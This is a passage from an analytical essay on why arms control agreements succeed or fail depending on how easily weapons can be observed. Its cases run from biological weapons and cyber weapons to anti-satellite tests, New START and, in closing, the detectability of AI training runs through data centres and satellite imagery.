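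Germs also reproduce. If a bacterium divided every half hour, it could become a trillion bacteria within 20 hours, weighing about a gram. The accounting used to detect missing plutonium would therefore be useless in a biology laboratory, where a thief could take a drop and let the rest grow back overnight. Destroying a stockpile also achieves less, because one frozen vial is enough to replace it. The law can't simply ban such vials, since researchers need live germs to develop vaccines and treatments.

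Lists of forbidden agents are less useful in biology too, because nobody can list a virus before it has been designed. When the working group met in August 2026, its chair cited reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses never seen in nature.

Chemical and biological weapons differ less clearly in their equipment, because both industries use plants that can make many different products. But biological production has become easier to hide. Vaynman and Volpe note that small-scale equipment suitable for making weapons appeared in the 1990s, and that remote monitoring could not distinguish civilian from military work.

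Vaynman and Volpe give both technologies the same grades, which leave out these physical differences and so predict the same result for both. They explain the different results by whose worries prevailed in each case, and find that governments could win over chemical companies but not biotechnology companies. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results were known. It also depends on how many secrets an industry has left to protect, not only on how widely people use its products.

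In 1972 the Soviet Union was refusing on-site inspections of its missiles as well as its laboratories, so a chemical treaty finished that year would probably have lacked inspectors too. The lack of inspections in the original biological treaty is therefore weak evidence that biological weapons are harder to inspect than chemical ones. The failure to add inspections in 2001 is stronger evidence, because by then Russia and the United States had accepted inspections of both their missiles and their chemical plants.

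Inspectors might well have caught the Soviet biological programme, because its facilities were large. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites under a separate arrangement. Their hosts denied everything, but the visitors saw large production equipment and chambers for testing how germs spread through the air, which were hard to explain as part of work on medicines. So in 1972 the main obstacle to useful inspections was political. By 2001 the Soviet objection had gone, but a state no longer needed anything as large as Biopreparat to make a biological weapon.

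## Rules on conduct where possession cannot be checked

Arms agreements can limit possession, meaning the weapons a state may make and keep, or conduct, meaning what a state may do with its weapons. A town that worries about fireworks has a similar choice. It can forbid people to own them, but the police would have to search houses to enforce the ban. Or it can forbid people to set them off after dark, which the police can enforce just by listening, although they hear nothing until a rocket has gone up.

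The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and germs in war but not their possession, unlike the biological weapons treaty of 1972, which limits possession. Many members reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and Vaynman and Volpe call the Protocol closer to a promise not to use these weapons first than to a limit on weapons. In their account, governments banned only what they could observe because weapons work was hard to tell from ordinary industry.

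Even a rule on conduct needs careful wording. A declaration agreed at The Hague in 1899 banned the use of projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the French lines, and Germany argued that a cylinder was not a projectile. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poisonous gas in war, however an army delivered it.

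### When the Geneva Protocol held and when it failed

During the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of gas, but none of them used it on the battlefields of Europe. The Geneva Protocol's ban on using gas may have had little to do with this, and fear of retaliation probably mattered more. In 1942 Winston Churchill threatened to use gas on military targets across Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. The United States also refrained, although it did not join the protocol until 1975.

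The Geneva Protocol's ban on using chemical weapons failed when the victim could not retaliate. Italian aircraft sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians from December 1935, although both countries belonged to the protocol. Foreign doctors treated the burns, so the gas attacks were well known. The League of Nations had already imposed limited sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but it lifted them in 1936.

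Iraq began using mustard gas against Iran in 1983, although both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war. In March 1984 UN specialists examined patients and samples in Iran and confirmed the use of mustard gas and tabun, a nerve agent. Two years later the Security Council named Iraq as responsible. It imposed no sanctions, partly because several powerful governments did not want Iran to win, and Iraq went on using gas until the war ended in 1988.

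Outsiders can't always tell that someone has used a banned weapon. Japan, which had signed the Geneva Protocol but not ratified it, dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese cities in the early 1940s, but plague also spreads naturally, so an outbreak alone didn't prove an attack. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying a toxin that fell on villages in Laos and Cambodia as "yellow rain". Scientists who examined samples found mostly pollen, and argued that the yellow spots were bee droppings.

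A government that weighs only costs and benefits will obey a rule on conduct if

d × a × r × C > B

Here d is the chance that others notice a violation, a is the chance that they identify who did it, and r is the chance that they then respond. C is the harm that response does to the violator, and B is what the violator gains. In Iraq's case d and a were close to 1, but r was close to 0, so better detection would have changed little. In the Second World War r was high, because each side expected the other to retaliate with gas.

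### Why no treaty limits cyber weapons

A cyber weapon is a program that breaks into computers or stops them from working. It has almost no physical footprint. Stuxnet, which outsiders discovered in 2010, was about half a megabyte of code, so thousands of copies would fit on a memory stick. It may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz by making them spin at damaging speeds. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. Satellites can't photograph such a weapon, and its owner can copy it perfectly at no cost. An inspector who watched a government delete one could not know whether another copy existed.

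Distinctiveness is just as low. Companies pay for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's network and report its weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe put this market at $1–2 billion in 2021. The testers' programs do much the same things as an attacker's, and criminals and spies have often used Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for testers. A test differs from an attack mainly in whether the network's owner agreed to it.

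Inspection would also destroy the weapons it was meant to count. Many cyber weapons exploit a flaw that the maker of the target software does not know about. Once an inspector has seen such a weapon, their government can have the flaw repaired, whereas a missile still works after someone has examined it. In 2017 a group published attack tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had issued a repair for the most important flaw the month before, but many computers had not installed it. Within weeks, hackers had built one of the stolen tools into WannaCry, a program that spread to about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The American and British governments said the hackers were North Korean. Inspectors who learned the details of a weapon could therefore disarm it or copy it.

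Cyber weapons are also highly integrated, since armies, intelligence agencies and companies all use similar tools on networks that hold their other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe place them in the dead zone and count the lack of any treaty as strong support for their theory. Their argument about the technology is convincing, but the lack of a treaty is weaker evidence than they suggest. The United States did not want one, so a ban might have failed even if inspectors could have counted programs as easily as missile silos. American and Russian military delegations discussed a ban in 1996. Russia then repeatedly proposed cyber disarmament at the United Nations, and the United States consistently opposed it, probably because it had the most capable cyber forces and so had the most to give up. Western governments also suspected that Russia's idea of "information security" included control of political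 speech.

### The rules states have accepted in cyberspace

In July 2015 experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary cyber norms. The norms say that a state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, or attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies. It also should not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber operations. Nearly all the norms concern conduct. The one that comes closest to limiting arsenals encourages states to report software flaws responsibly, since a flaw soon stops being useful as a weapon once it has been reported and repaired.

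On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on states to follow the norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

The next group of experts failed to agree in 2017, but all UN members accepted the norms by consensus in March 2021. In July 2025 they agreed to set up the first permanent UN body on the subject, the Global Mechanism (Meyer, 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*). It inherits the eleven voluntary norms, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. At its first full session, in July 2026, Russia again called for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAMIB, a Russian association. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational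 session of the Global Mechanism* notes that all decisions need consensus, so a single government can block a binding rule. UNODA has scheduled meetings of the body's specialist groups for 7–11 December 2026.

Two governments can sometimes agree on a narrower rule. In September 2015 the United States and China each promised not to steal trade secrets by computer for the benefit of their companies. They did not give up hacking for military or political intelligence. Known intrusions by Chinese groups fell sharply around that time, but the decline had already started in 2014. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

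Governments have also tried to control the tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013 it added "intrusion software" to its lists, mainly because European companies were selling surveillance programs to repressive governments. The new entry covered systems for creating, delivering and controlling such software, and the technology for developing it.

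Security researchers found that this description fitted their own work. To show that a flaw is dangerous, a researcher often writes a program that exploits it and sends the program to the software's maker, who may be abroad. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the control, and companies and researchers sent more than 200 comments, most of them critical. They warned that a firm might need an export licence to tell its own foreign staff about a flaw. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where competitors reveal flaws so that makers can fix them, because export rules were difficult to comply with.

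The Commerce Department dropped its proposal. In December 2017 the members of the arrangement exempted technology that people exchange to report flaws or respond to attacks, and the United States applied the control in 2022. The members had originally tried to define a weapon by what the code does. The exemptions work because they depend on conduct, specifically why someone is sending the code.

Treaties on cybercrime do not cover arsenals. The Budapest Convention of 2001 standardises its members' criminal laws on offences such as breaking into computers. The UN adopted a broader convention in December 2024, which opened for signature in Hanoi the following October and needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Both require governments to pursue criminals and help each other collect evidence. Neither limits what a government's own hackers may do to another state.

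### Finding out who did it

Detection is usually enough to enforce a limit on possession, because a missile silo in Siberia can only be Russian. A rule on conduct also needs attribution, which means establishing who carried out an act. For most weapons this is straightforward, but a cyberattack can pass through hacked computers in several countries before it reaches its target.

To identify an attacker, investigators compare the code with code from earlier attacks, trace the servers it contacted, and look at when the attackers worked and who stood to gain. Attackers can fake some of these clues. In February 2018 a program disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and its code contained features that pointed to North Korea. Researchers soon found that someone had planted one of the main clues. The United States did not charge Russian officers over the attack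 until October 2020.

The best evidence of who carried out a cyberattack often comes from spying on the attacker. A government that publishes this evidence may lose the source, but otherwise it has to ask others to take its word. The same dilemma discourages governments from asking for challenge inspections of chemical sites. In June 2017 a program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. The United States and Britain did not publicly blame the Russian military until February 2018, and Russia denied responsibility.

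Attributing a cyberattack is possible but slow, and the result is open to dispute. As an invented example, suppose that others notice an attack 80% of the time, correctly identify the attacker in half of those cases, and respond to 30% of the attacks they can attribute. The chance of a response is 12%, so to deter the attacker, the response would have to inflict a loss more than eight times the gain from the attack. If everyone could see the act and who did it, the chance would be 30%, and a loss a little over three times the gain would be enough.

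### Missile tests that leave debris

A missile strike on a satellite is easy to detect. Early-warning satellites pick up the rocket's heat and show where it took off, and radar then tracks the debris. Responsibility has also been easy to establish because each country that has carried out such a test destroyed its own satellite. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*, nobody disputes who conducted the tests.

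In November 2021 a Russian missile destroyed an old Russian satellite, and the seven people aboard the International Space Station sheltered in their capsules. On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". A direct-ascent missile flies straight up from the Earth instead of attacking from orbit. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) reports that the State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties".

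That December the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same promise, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* counts 37 other countries that had made the promise by January 2025. But only one of the four countries that have destroyed a satellite with a missile has promised to stop.

| Country | Latest destructive test | Trackable debris | UN vote, 2022 | Pledge |
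|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2007 | More than 3,500 pieces | Against | No |
| United States | 2008 | About 175 | For | Yes |
| India | 2019 | About 130 | Abstained | No |
| Russia | 2021 | More than 1,500 | Against | No |

Anti-satellite talks failed in the 1970s partly because negotiators could not say which spacecraft were weapons. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* describes how the United States and its allies later moved from arguing about how to classify objects to asking which behaviour was responsible. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* argues that a ban on destructive anti-satellite tests is the space rule best suited to binding law, because a test that destroys something in orbit "needs no definition".

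The pledge is easy to check partly because it prohibits so little. A state can still develop the weapon and use it in a war. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) points out that the pledge also allows a state to fire at an empty point in space. A state can also practise by firing at missiles, because an interceptor built for missile defence can reach many satellites. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a rocket that burns out at speed v can travel at most v²/g along the ground, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and v²/2g straight up, which is half as far. An interceptor with a range of 2,000 km can therefore climb to about 1,000 km, which is higher than the satellite that China destroyed at 865 km in 2007.

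China and Russia want a treaty against weapons in orbit instead of the test pledge. The treaty would restrict the orbital interceptors that the United States plans for its Golden Dome missile defence, while the pledge restricts missiles that China and Russia have tested. The Lowy Institute concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it gives up little. Some other governments are also dissatisfied. Pakistan's delegate told a United Nations committee that regulating behaviour while ignoring capabilities risks the weaponisation of space.

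American support for the pledge may be weakening. In July 2026 the United States told a UN working group that it preferred voluntary rules and listed seven proposals, which did not include the pledge. In September the secretary of the air force said that the country had weapons in orbit, the first such acknowledgement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). No law prevents a president from dropping the pledge. In 1985 Congress barred American tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from testing, but the following year President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban.

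Other acts in orbit are visible but harder to interpret. In March 2025 American officers said China was practising "dogfighting" in space. Raju (2026) replies in *Space security governance* that the manoeuvres involved five of China's own spacecraft and showed no preparation for combat. Raju adds that international law does not explicitly require a state to announce a close approach or keep its distance. A minimum-distance rule would be easier to check than a ban on hostile approaches, because radar can measure distance but not intent.

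### When a response comes too late

Vaynman and Volpe advise governments to focus on managing behaviour rather than limiting capabilities for technologies in the dead zone, which they expect to include artificial intelligence. They acknowledge that states can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done, but think this risk may be tolerable because rules on behaviour avoid much of the need for inspections.

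Whether a rule on conduct alone is tolerable depends on the damage a violation would do. A gas attack on one trench left the victim's army able to retaliate, and the threat of retaliation could deter the next attack. A contagious germ could spread around the world before anyone established that it was a weapon, and punishing the attacker would not stop it. This is a reason to ban the possession of biological weapons even without inspectors, since the ban at least makes a stockpile illegal before anyone uses it. Anti-satellite tests also do lasting damage. More than 2,500 pieces of debris from China's 2007 test were still in orbit 18 years later, so a state that broke a test ban would endanger other countries' satellites however quickly they responded.

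A rule on conduct can sometimes take effect before the worst harm occurs. A nuclear test ban limits conduct, but it also makes new weapons harder to develop, because designers want to see a new design explode before they rely on it. This works only if the weapon needs a visible step before it can be used. The Federation of American Scientists considers destructive tests unnecessary for an anti-satellite missile, because satellites follow predictable paths and are easier to hit than warheads. The Lowy Institute expects a Pentagon planner to answer that a weapon is hard to trust if nobody can test it destructively. If the planner is right, a ban on destructive tests would restrain the missiles as well as prevent debris. A test ban would not restrain cyber weapons in this way, because their makers can rehearse an attack on a copy of the target's computers in a locked room.

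## How much of the record physical legibility explains

Rival states have signed treaties on missile silos, which are easy to count, but none on cyber weapons, which nobody can count. Such examples are weak evidence because they can be chosen to fit almost any theory, and anyone who knows how a negotiation ended can usually find a physical reason for it. A fairer test would grade the properties of every kind of weapon by fixed rules and compare the grades with the agreements governments reached. Vaynman and Volpe tried to do this for two properties, distinctiveness and integration.

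### Twenty-four technologies in four groups

Their list has 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since the start of the Industrial Revolution, from torpedoes and airships to lasers and drones. They checked it against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 to make sure it included everything governments had limited. Five technologies (rockets, spacecraft, biotechnology, firearms and drones) changed grade and are counted twice, which makes 29 episodes.

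| Group | Episodes | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive, few uses | 2: long-range rockets since 1970, spacecraft before 1970 | Best prospects | Agreements on both |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses (the dead zone) | 5: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, spacecraft since 1970 | Agreements fail | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention |
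| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6: nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, early rockets, early firearms, hypersonic vehicles | Some agreements, narrow in scope or with intrusive inspections | Agreements on the first three |
| Distinctive, many uses | 16, including warships, aircraft, artillery and armoured vehicles | Some agreements, with few or restricted inspections | Agreements in many cases |

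The group of 16 is better evidence about how agreements are designed than about whether states sign them. Governments relied entirely on their own intelligence in eight instances and admitted inspectors but restricted them in seven. The armistice that ended the Korean War, for example, allowed inspectors to count weapons only at named ports of entry. This pattern fits the idea that states avoid inspections of widely used technology when they can recognise the weapons without inspectors.

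The sharpest contrast is between the top two groups in the table. Governments reached agreements in both episodes in the first, favourable group and in one of the five in the second. This is very little evidence, since three agreements distributed at random among these seven episodes would include both favourable ones with probability 3/7 × 2/6, or one in seven. The two favourable episodes also involved the same two governments within a few years of each other, so they are hardly independent.

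Some of the failures in the dead zone have simpler explanations too. Motor vehicles are in that category because a pickup truck with a machine gun bolted to the back looks like any other pickup once someone removes the gun. But two rivals would save little by giving up such trucks, so the lack of a treaty is almost no evidence that the difficulty of inspection prevented one.

### How the grades were set

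Vaynman and Volpe designed the theory and also graded the technologies, knowing how each negotiation had ended. They published their coding rules, which include a final check on whether a different definition of a technology would change its grade. But they still had to decide how much weight to give each attribute, and two of their decisions affect the results.

Chemical technology and modern biotechnology have identical grades, but Vaynman and Volpe put the first in the group where agreements are possible and the second in the dead zone. They separated the two by whose worries had prevailed, which they could know only by studying the negotiations. If chemical weapons were moved to the dead zone, it would contain two treaties in six episodes, and one of those treaties has some of the strictest inspections in arms control.

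The other decision was to start the modern biotechnology episode in 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. By Vaynman and Volpe's own account, civilian uses multiplied after 1973, when genetic engineering became practical. The Biological Weapons Convention had opened for signature in 1972. If the modern episode started in 1973 instead, the dead zone would contain no agreements, which would fit the theory. But the convention would then belong with early biotechnology, where the theory expects either a narrow agreement or intrusive inspections, and the convention is not narrow and does not provide for intrusive inspections.

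Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as "moderate" support for their prediction that agreements in the dead zone fail, because the Soviet Union broke it and later attempts to add inspections failed. This is a reasonable reading of the history, but the prediction is hard to prove wrong if both a treaty and the absence of one can support it.

The list also leaves out anything that is not a weapon or a weapon's platform, including components and the means of production. Vaynman and Volpe briefly grade some of these, and semiconductors, electricity and high-performance computers would all fall in the dead zone. Nobody has seriously tried to negotiate limits on such things, since rivals gain little from mutual restraint in making engines or computers. Vaynman and Volpe excluded them partly because counting each one as a failed agreement would have inflated their theory's score.

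This was a fair choice, but it means the dataset can't show whether states could control a weapon through its ingredients. The nuclear case suggests that they sometimes can. Vaynman and Volpe grade nuclear technology on the capacity to make plutonium and enriched uranium, which is a means of production, and it is among their best examples of a difficult technology that states managed to inspect. When they forecast that attempts to control military AI will fail, they are grading the software, and the dataset has no comparable test for the chips.

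For these reasons, the dataset works better as a collection of case histories than as a statistical test. Its most convincing cases are rockets and spacecraft, because in each the technology changed while the two governments stayed the same.

### Agreements without inspectors

Governments can reach an agreement without legibility, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention. The American decision to sign it showed that a government can accept a limit it cannot check if it does not much mind being cheated.

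The 1991 cuts to short-range nuclear weapons are a harder case for the theory. President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons and destroy thousands of them, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar measures. Governments did value these weapons, and the warheads are small and easy to hide. Both sides still made deep cuts without a treaty or inspections, though the Cold War was ending and each had its own reasons to want the weapons withdrawn.

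Whether Russia kept its promises is disputed. In February 2026 the American under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno told the disarmament conference in Geneva that Russia had retained, modernised and expanded its short-range systems. *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026) contains the text of his statement. Russia has long maintained that it kept its word. Without inspections or agreed figures, outsiders have little evidence to settle the dispute.

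The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also had no inspectors, but for a different reason. It limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, which were too large to hide easily and took years to build. The total weight of each navy's battleships was capped at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. A new battleship could displace no more than 35,000 tons. Naval attachés, spies and newspapers monitored compliance, and none of the five navies is known to have built a secret battleship while the treaty was in force.

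The treaty capped the size of each cruiser, a smaller type of warship, at 10,000 tons but did not cap the number. The navies then raced to build cruisers of almost exactly the permitted size. Cruisers were nearly as easy to count as battleships, but the governments had left their number uncapped because they could not agree on how many each country should have. A later treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped the cruiser fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan.

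States that cheated did so on the weight of their ships, which was the hardest violation to see because foreigners could count ships but not weigh them. Italy's Zara-class cruisers were roughly 1,500 tons over the limit. That much extra weight lowers a ship of that size by about half a metre, less than the difference between full and empty fuel tanks, so an observer on the quay could learn little from the waterline. Several Japanese cruisers were also too heavy. Germany, which had accepted separate limits in a 1935 agreement with Britain, declared the battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons when it displaced nearly 42,000.

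The naval limits ended because Japan openly left them. Many Japanese officers resented a ceiling set at three-fifths of the American one, and in November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, whose government had accepted the London treaty. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of another conference after the other powers refused it equality. The following year it began building the battleship Yamato, of about 64,000 tons, behind screens that hid the dock, and American intelligence badly underestimated the ship's size. This suggests that battleships had been easy to observe partly because governments were willing to build them in view.

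### The end of New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited weapons that are unusually easy to count. The United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could have up to 800 launchers in all, including those not in use. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number. The countries exchanged full data twice a year, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. By February 2023 they had completed 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account in an international law journal.

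The United States and Russia agreed to suspend inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. When the United States announced in August 2022 that it intended to resume them, Russia immediately declared all its facilities temporarily exempt, arguing that Western sanctions over the war in Ukraine had made the arrangement one-sided. TASS, the Russian state news agency, lists the complaints as a ban on the aircraft that carried Russian inspectors, problems with transit visas and difficulty paying for services. The United States replied that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming, and that the exemption clause was for specific problems at specific sites.

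On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the New START treaty. The Russian foreign ministry accused the United States of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" and called this a fundamental change of circumstances. These stated reasons had little to do with the earlier complaints about flights and visas. Russia promised to respect the numerical limits but stopped sending data, and the United States later withheld its own.

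The weapons were as visible as before, and American intelligence could still monitor most of them. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) did not certify that Russia was complying, because Russia was refusing inspections. But the department had "high confidence" that Russia had carried out no large-scale activity above the limits that year, according to a passage quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. The department added that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year.

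That doubt concerned warheads, which satellites can't count. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit of 1,550, so two more would have broken the treaty. But a few extra warheads would not change the balance of forces, so by the usual test of military significance the treaty remained verifiable to the end.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered the previous September to keep observing its limits for a year, and President Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports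 that their statement contained no steps towards limits. At the start of December there were still no negotiations on a successor treaty, as the association's director, Daryl Kimball, complained in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

DiNanno acknowledged that the treaty's inspections and data exchanges had been useful, but he objected to what it left out. It covered almost all deployed American nuclear weapons but only part of Russia's arsenal, because it did not limit short-range weapons or some new systems, such as a nuclear-powered torpedo. It also covered no Chinese weapons, although the United States expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

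Legibility may have contributed to the gap in the Russian limits, because treaties built around counting silos, submarines and bombers cannot easily cover small warheads in storage. But Russia also valued its short-range weapons as a counterweight to the West's stronger conventional forces, and would have resisted limiting them anyway. Legibility explains none of the Chinese gap, because China's silos are as easy to count as Russia's and no treaty has limited them. In 2021 civilian researchers found three new fields of Chinese missile silos in commercial satellite pictures.

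### Military value, parity, numbers and domestic politics

Governments may simply give up weapons they do not want. This explains well the bans on biological weapons and on bombs in orbit, because American officials saw little military use for either weapon. It does not explain the SALT agreements or New START, which limited the weapons that both sides valued most.

Parity, or rough equality between the parties, explains more. The Soviet Union refused a missile freeze when it was behind and negotiated once it had caught up. China's ambassador for disarmament said in February 2026 that China would not join nuclear disarmament talks at this stage and that the two largest nuclear powers must cut first. But states sometimes accept inequality. Japan did in 1922, and most members of the NPT have promised never to acquire weapons that five others may keep. Japan's later withdrawal suggests that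 an unequal limit is harder to keep than an equal one. Vaynman and Volpe predict that if China reaches parity by building silo-based missiles, verification should be a small obstacle to limiting them, whereas parity in cyber weapons would not make those any easier to limit.

The number of parties hardly matters in some agreements, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose more than 190 members all accept the same limit of zero. Limits above zero are harder to agree on because each state compares its own number with those of its rivals. Suppose that the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China together, so that U = R + C, while Russia insists on equality with the United States, so that R = U. Both can be satisfied only if C = 0, and China will not disarm. Neither demand is settled policy, but this simplified case shows how a third nuclear power can make a deal impossible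 even if every warhead is visible. The day before New START expired, Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said that real arms control was now impossible without China (Kimball, 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*).

Domestic politics can end an agreement even when the other conditions favour it. In Japan, the attack on Hamaguchi and the campaign behind it helped to do this. Domestic politics also decides whether governments let a dispute over one issue affect talks on another. For decades Washington and Moscow mostly kept nuclear talks separate from their other disputes. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* argues that this is probably no longer possible, because Russia now demands a broader improvement in relations before nuclear talks, and China broke off nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

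These explanations overlap, and few cases separate them, but two comparisons come close. In June 1979 the superpowers reached agreement on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons, which suggests that the weapons made the difference. Between 2010 and 2026, the weapons under New START stayed about as easy to count, but relations collapsed, China's arsenal grew, and the treaty ended. Either the technology or the politics can be enough to prevent an agreement.

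### Who decides what is adequate

No monitoring is perfect, so someone has to decide how much is enough. In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), a study of the long negotiations over nuclear testing, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argued that this is a political choice that technical experts can't make for a government. People who disagreed about verification usually disagreed first about other questions, such as how far the Soviet Union could be trusted or whether a test ban was worth having. The phrase "adequate verification" was convenient because people could support it whatever their answers to those questions.

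Her point can be put as a rule of thumb. A government that weighs up the risks will accept a treaty if

(1 − d) × c × H < N

where d is the chance of detecting serious cheating in time, c is the chance that the other side will try it, H is the harm if it succeeds, and N is the harm of having no treaty. The physical properties of a weapon mostly affect d. The other three quantities are judgements about a rival and about the future.

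Suppose, using invented numbers, that d is 90%, H is 100 and N is 5. An official who thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival will cheat expects a loss of 2 and signs. A colleague with the same satellite pictures who puts the chance at 80% expects a loss of 8 and refuses. Better monitoring could still lead both to sign, because the colleague would accept the treaty if the chance of detection rose above about 94%. But someone who thinks the country is better off without the treaty would refuse however good the monitoring was, since N is then negative. DiNanno took this position on New START, saying that even if the law had allowed another extension, it "would not have been beneficial for the United States".

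The same rule shows a limit to Gallagher's argument. If d is close to zero, a government will sign only if it trusts its rival or does not fear the weapon. In 1972 the United States estimated that both c and H were very low for biological weapons, but it was wrong about c.

The record therefore supports the claim that rivals that distrust each other and value the weapons in question rarely keep a binding limit unless each can check the other without spending more money or revealing more secrets than it is willing to. Legibility largely determines how much they must spend and reveal. It helps to explain which weapons a treaty covers, what the treaty counts and whether inspectors are needed, but it explains little about when rivals will want a treaty or how long they will keep wanting it.

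Physical legibility may also affect how agreements end, although there are too few cases to be sure. A state that wants to break a limit on something visible has to leave the agreement or be seen breaking it, which gives the other parties some warning. Japan had to give up the naval treaties before it could lay down the Yamato. By contrast, the Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention for nearly two decades while remaining a member.

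## AI training: data centres, power and chips

How much of an AI training run outsiders can detect depends on its size and on how quickly the company wants to finish it.

### A training run in chips, days and megawatts

Consider again a run of 10^26 FLOP, this time with chips that do not work at full speed, because in a large run they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Suppose that each H100 manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum. The run then needs

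10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

which is about 2.9 million chip-days. A company with 100,000 chips could finish in 29 days, and one with 10,000 chips in 290 days.

Each H100 draws a little over a kilowatt, including its share of the server around it, so the larger site needs over 100 megawatts (MW) and the smaller one over 10 MW. Both use about the same total energy, at least 70 million kilowatt-hours, which is roughly what 7,000 American homes use in a year. A company that can wait ten months instead of one can do the same work with a tenth of the power supply and cooling, and its site will be harder for outsiders to detect. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute maps the world's AI data centres, puts the cost of a site at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At that rate the larger site would cost about $3.8 billion and the smaller one $380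 million.

Neither would stand out in the industry in late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, enough to finish the example run in under three days. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### What satellites can see

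From above, an AI data centre is a large hall with a flat, pale roof. A warehouse can look much the same, so analysts rely on the equipment around the building. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a warehouse has lorries and loading bays along its sides, while a data centre has a substation and rows of backup generators that look like shipping containers. In the United States, the substation is usually an open grey yard full of transformers.

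The most useful clue is the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, and the machines that remove it usually stand outside the building or on its roof. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans on top, while cooling towers have a few fans several metres across. Commercial satellites can photograph both. Analysts can recognise most features at 50 cm per pixel, but they need about 30 cm or better to count the small fans.

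The construction of a data centre is easier to monitor than its operation. Satellites can record the clearing of the land, the foundations, the steel frame and the roof. Before the roof goes on, analysts can sometimes work out from images of the floor how many rows of computers the hall will hold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reported that the largest sites took, or planned to take, between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt. Smaller sites are built faster. Chinese builders routinely deliver 100 MW in under 12 months, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis. A rival would therefore have some warning of a new data centre, as it did of a new missile silo. But a company that already has a large data centre can begin a forbidden training run without building anything, and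 the run may last only a month.

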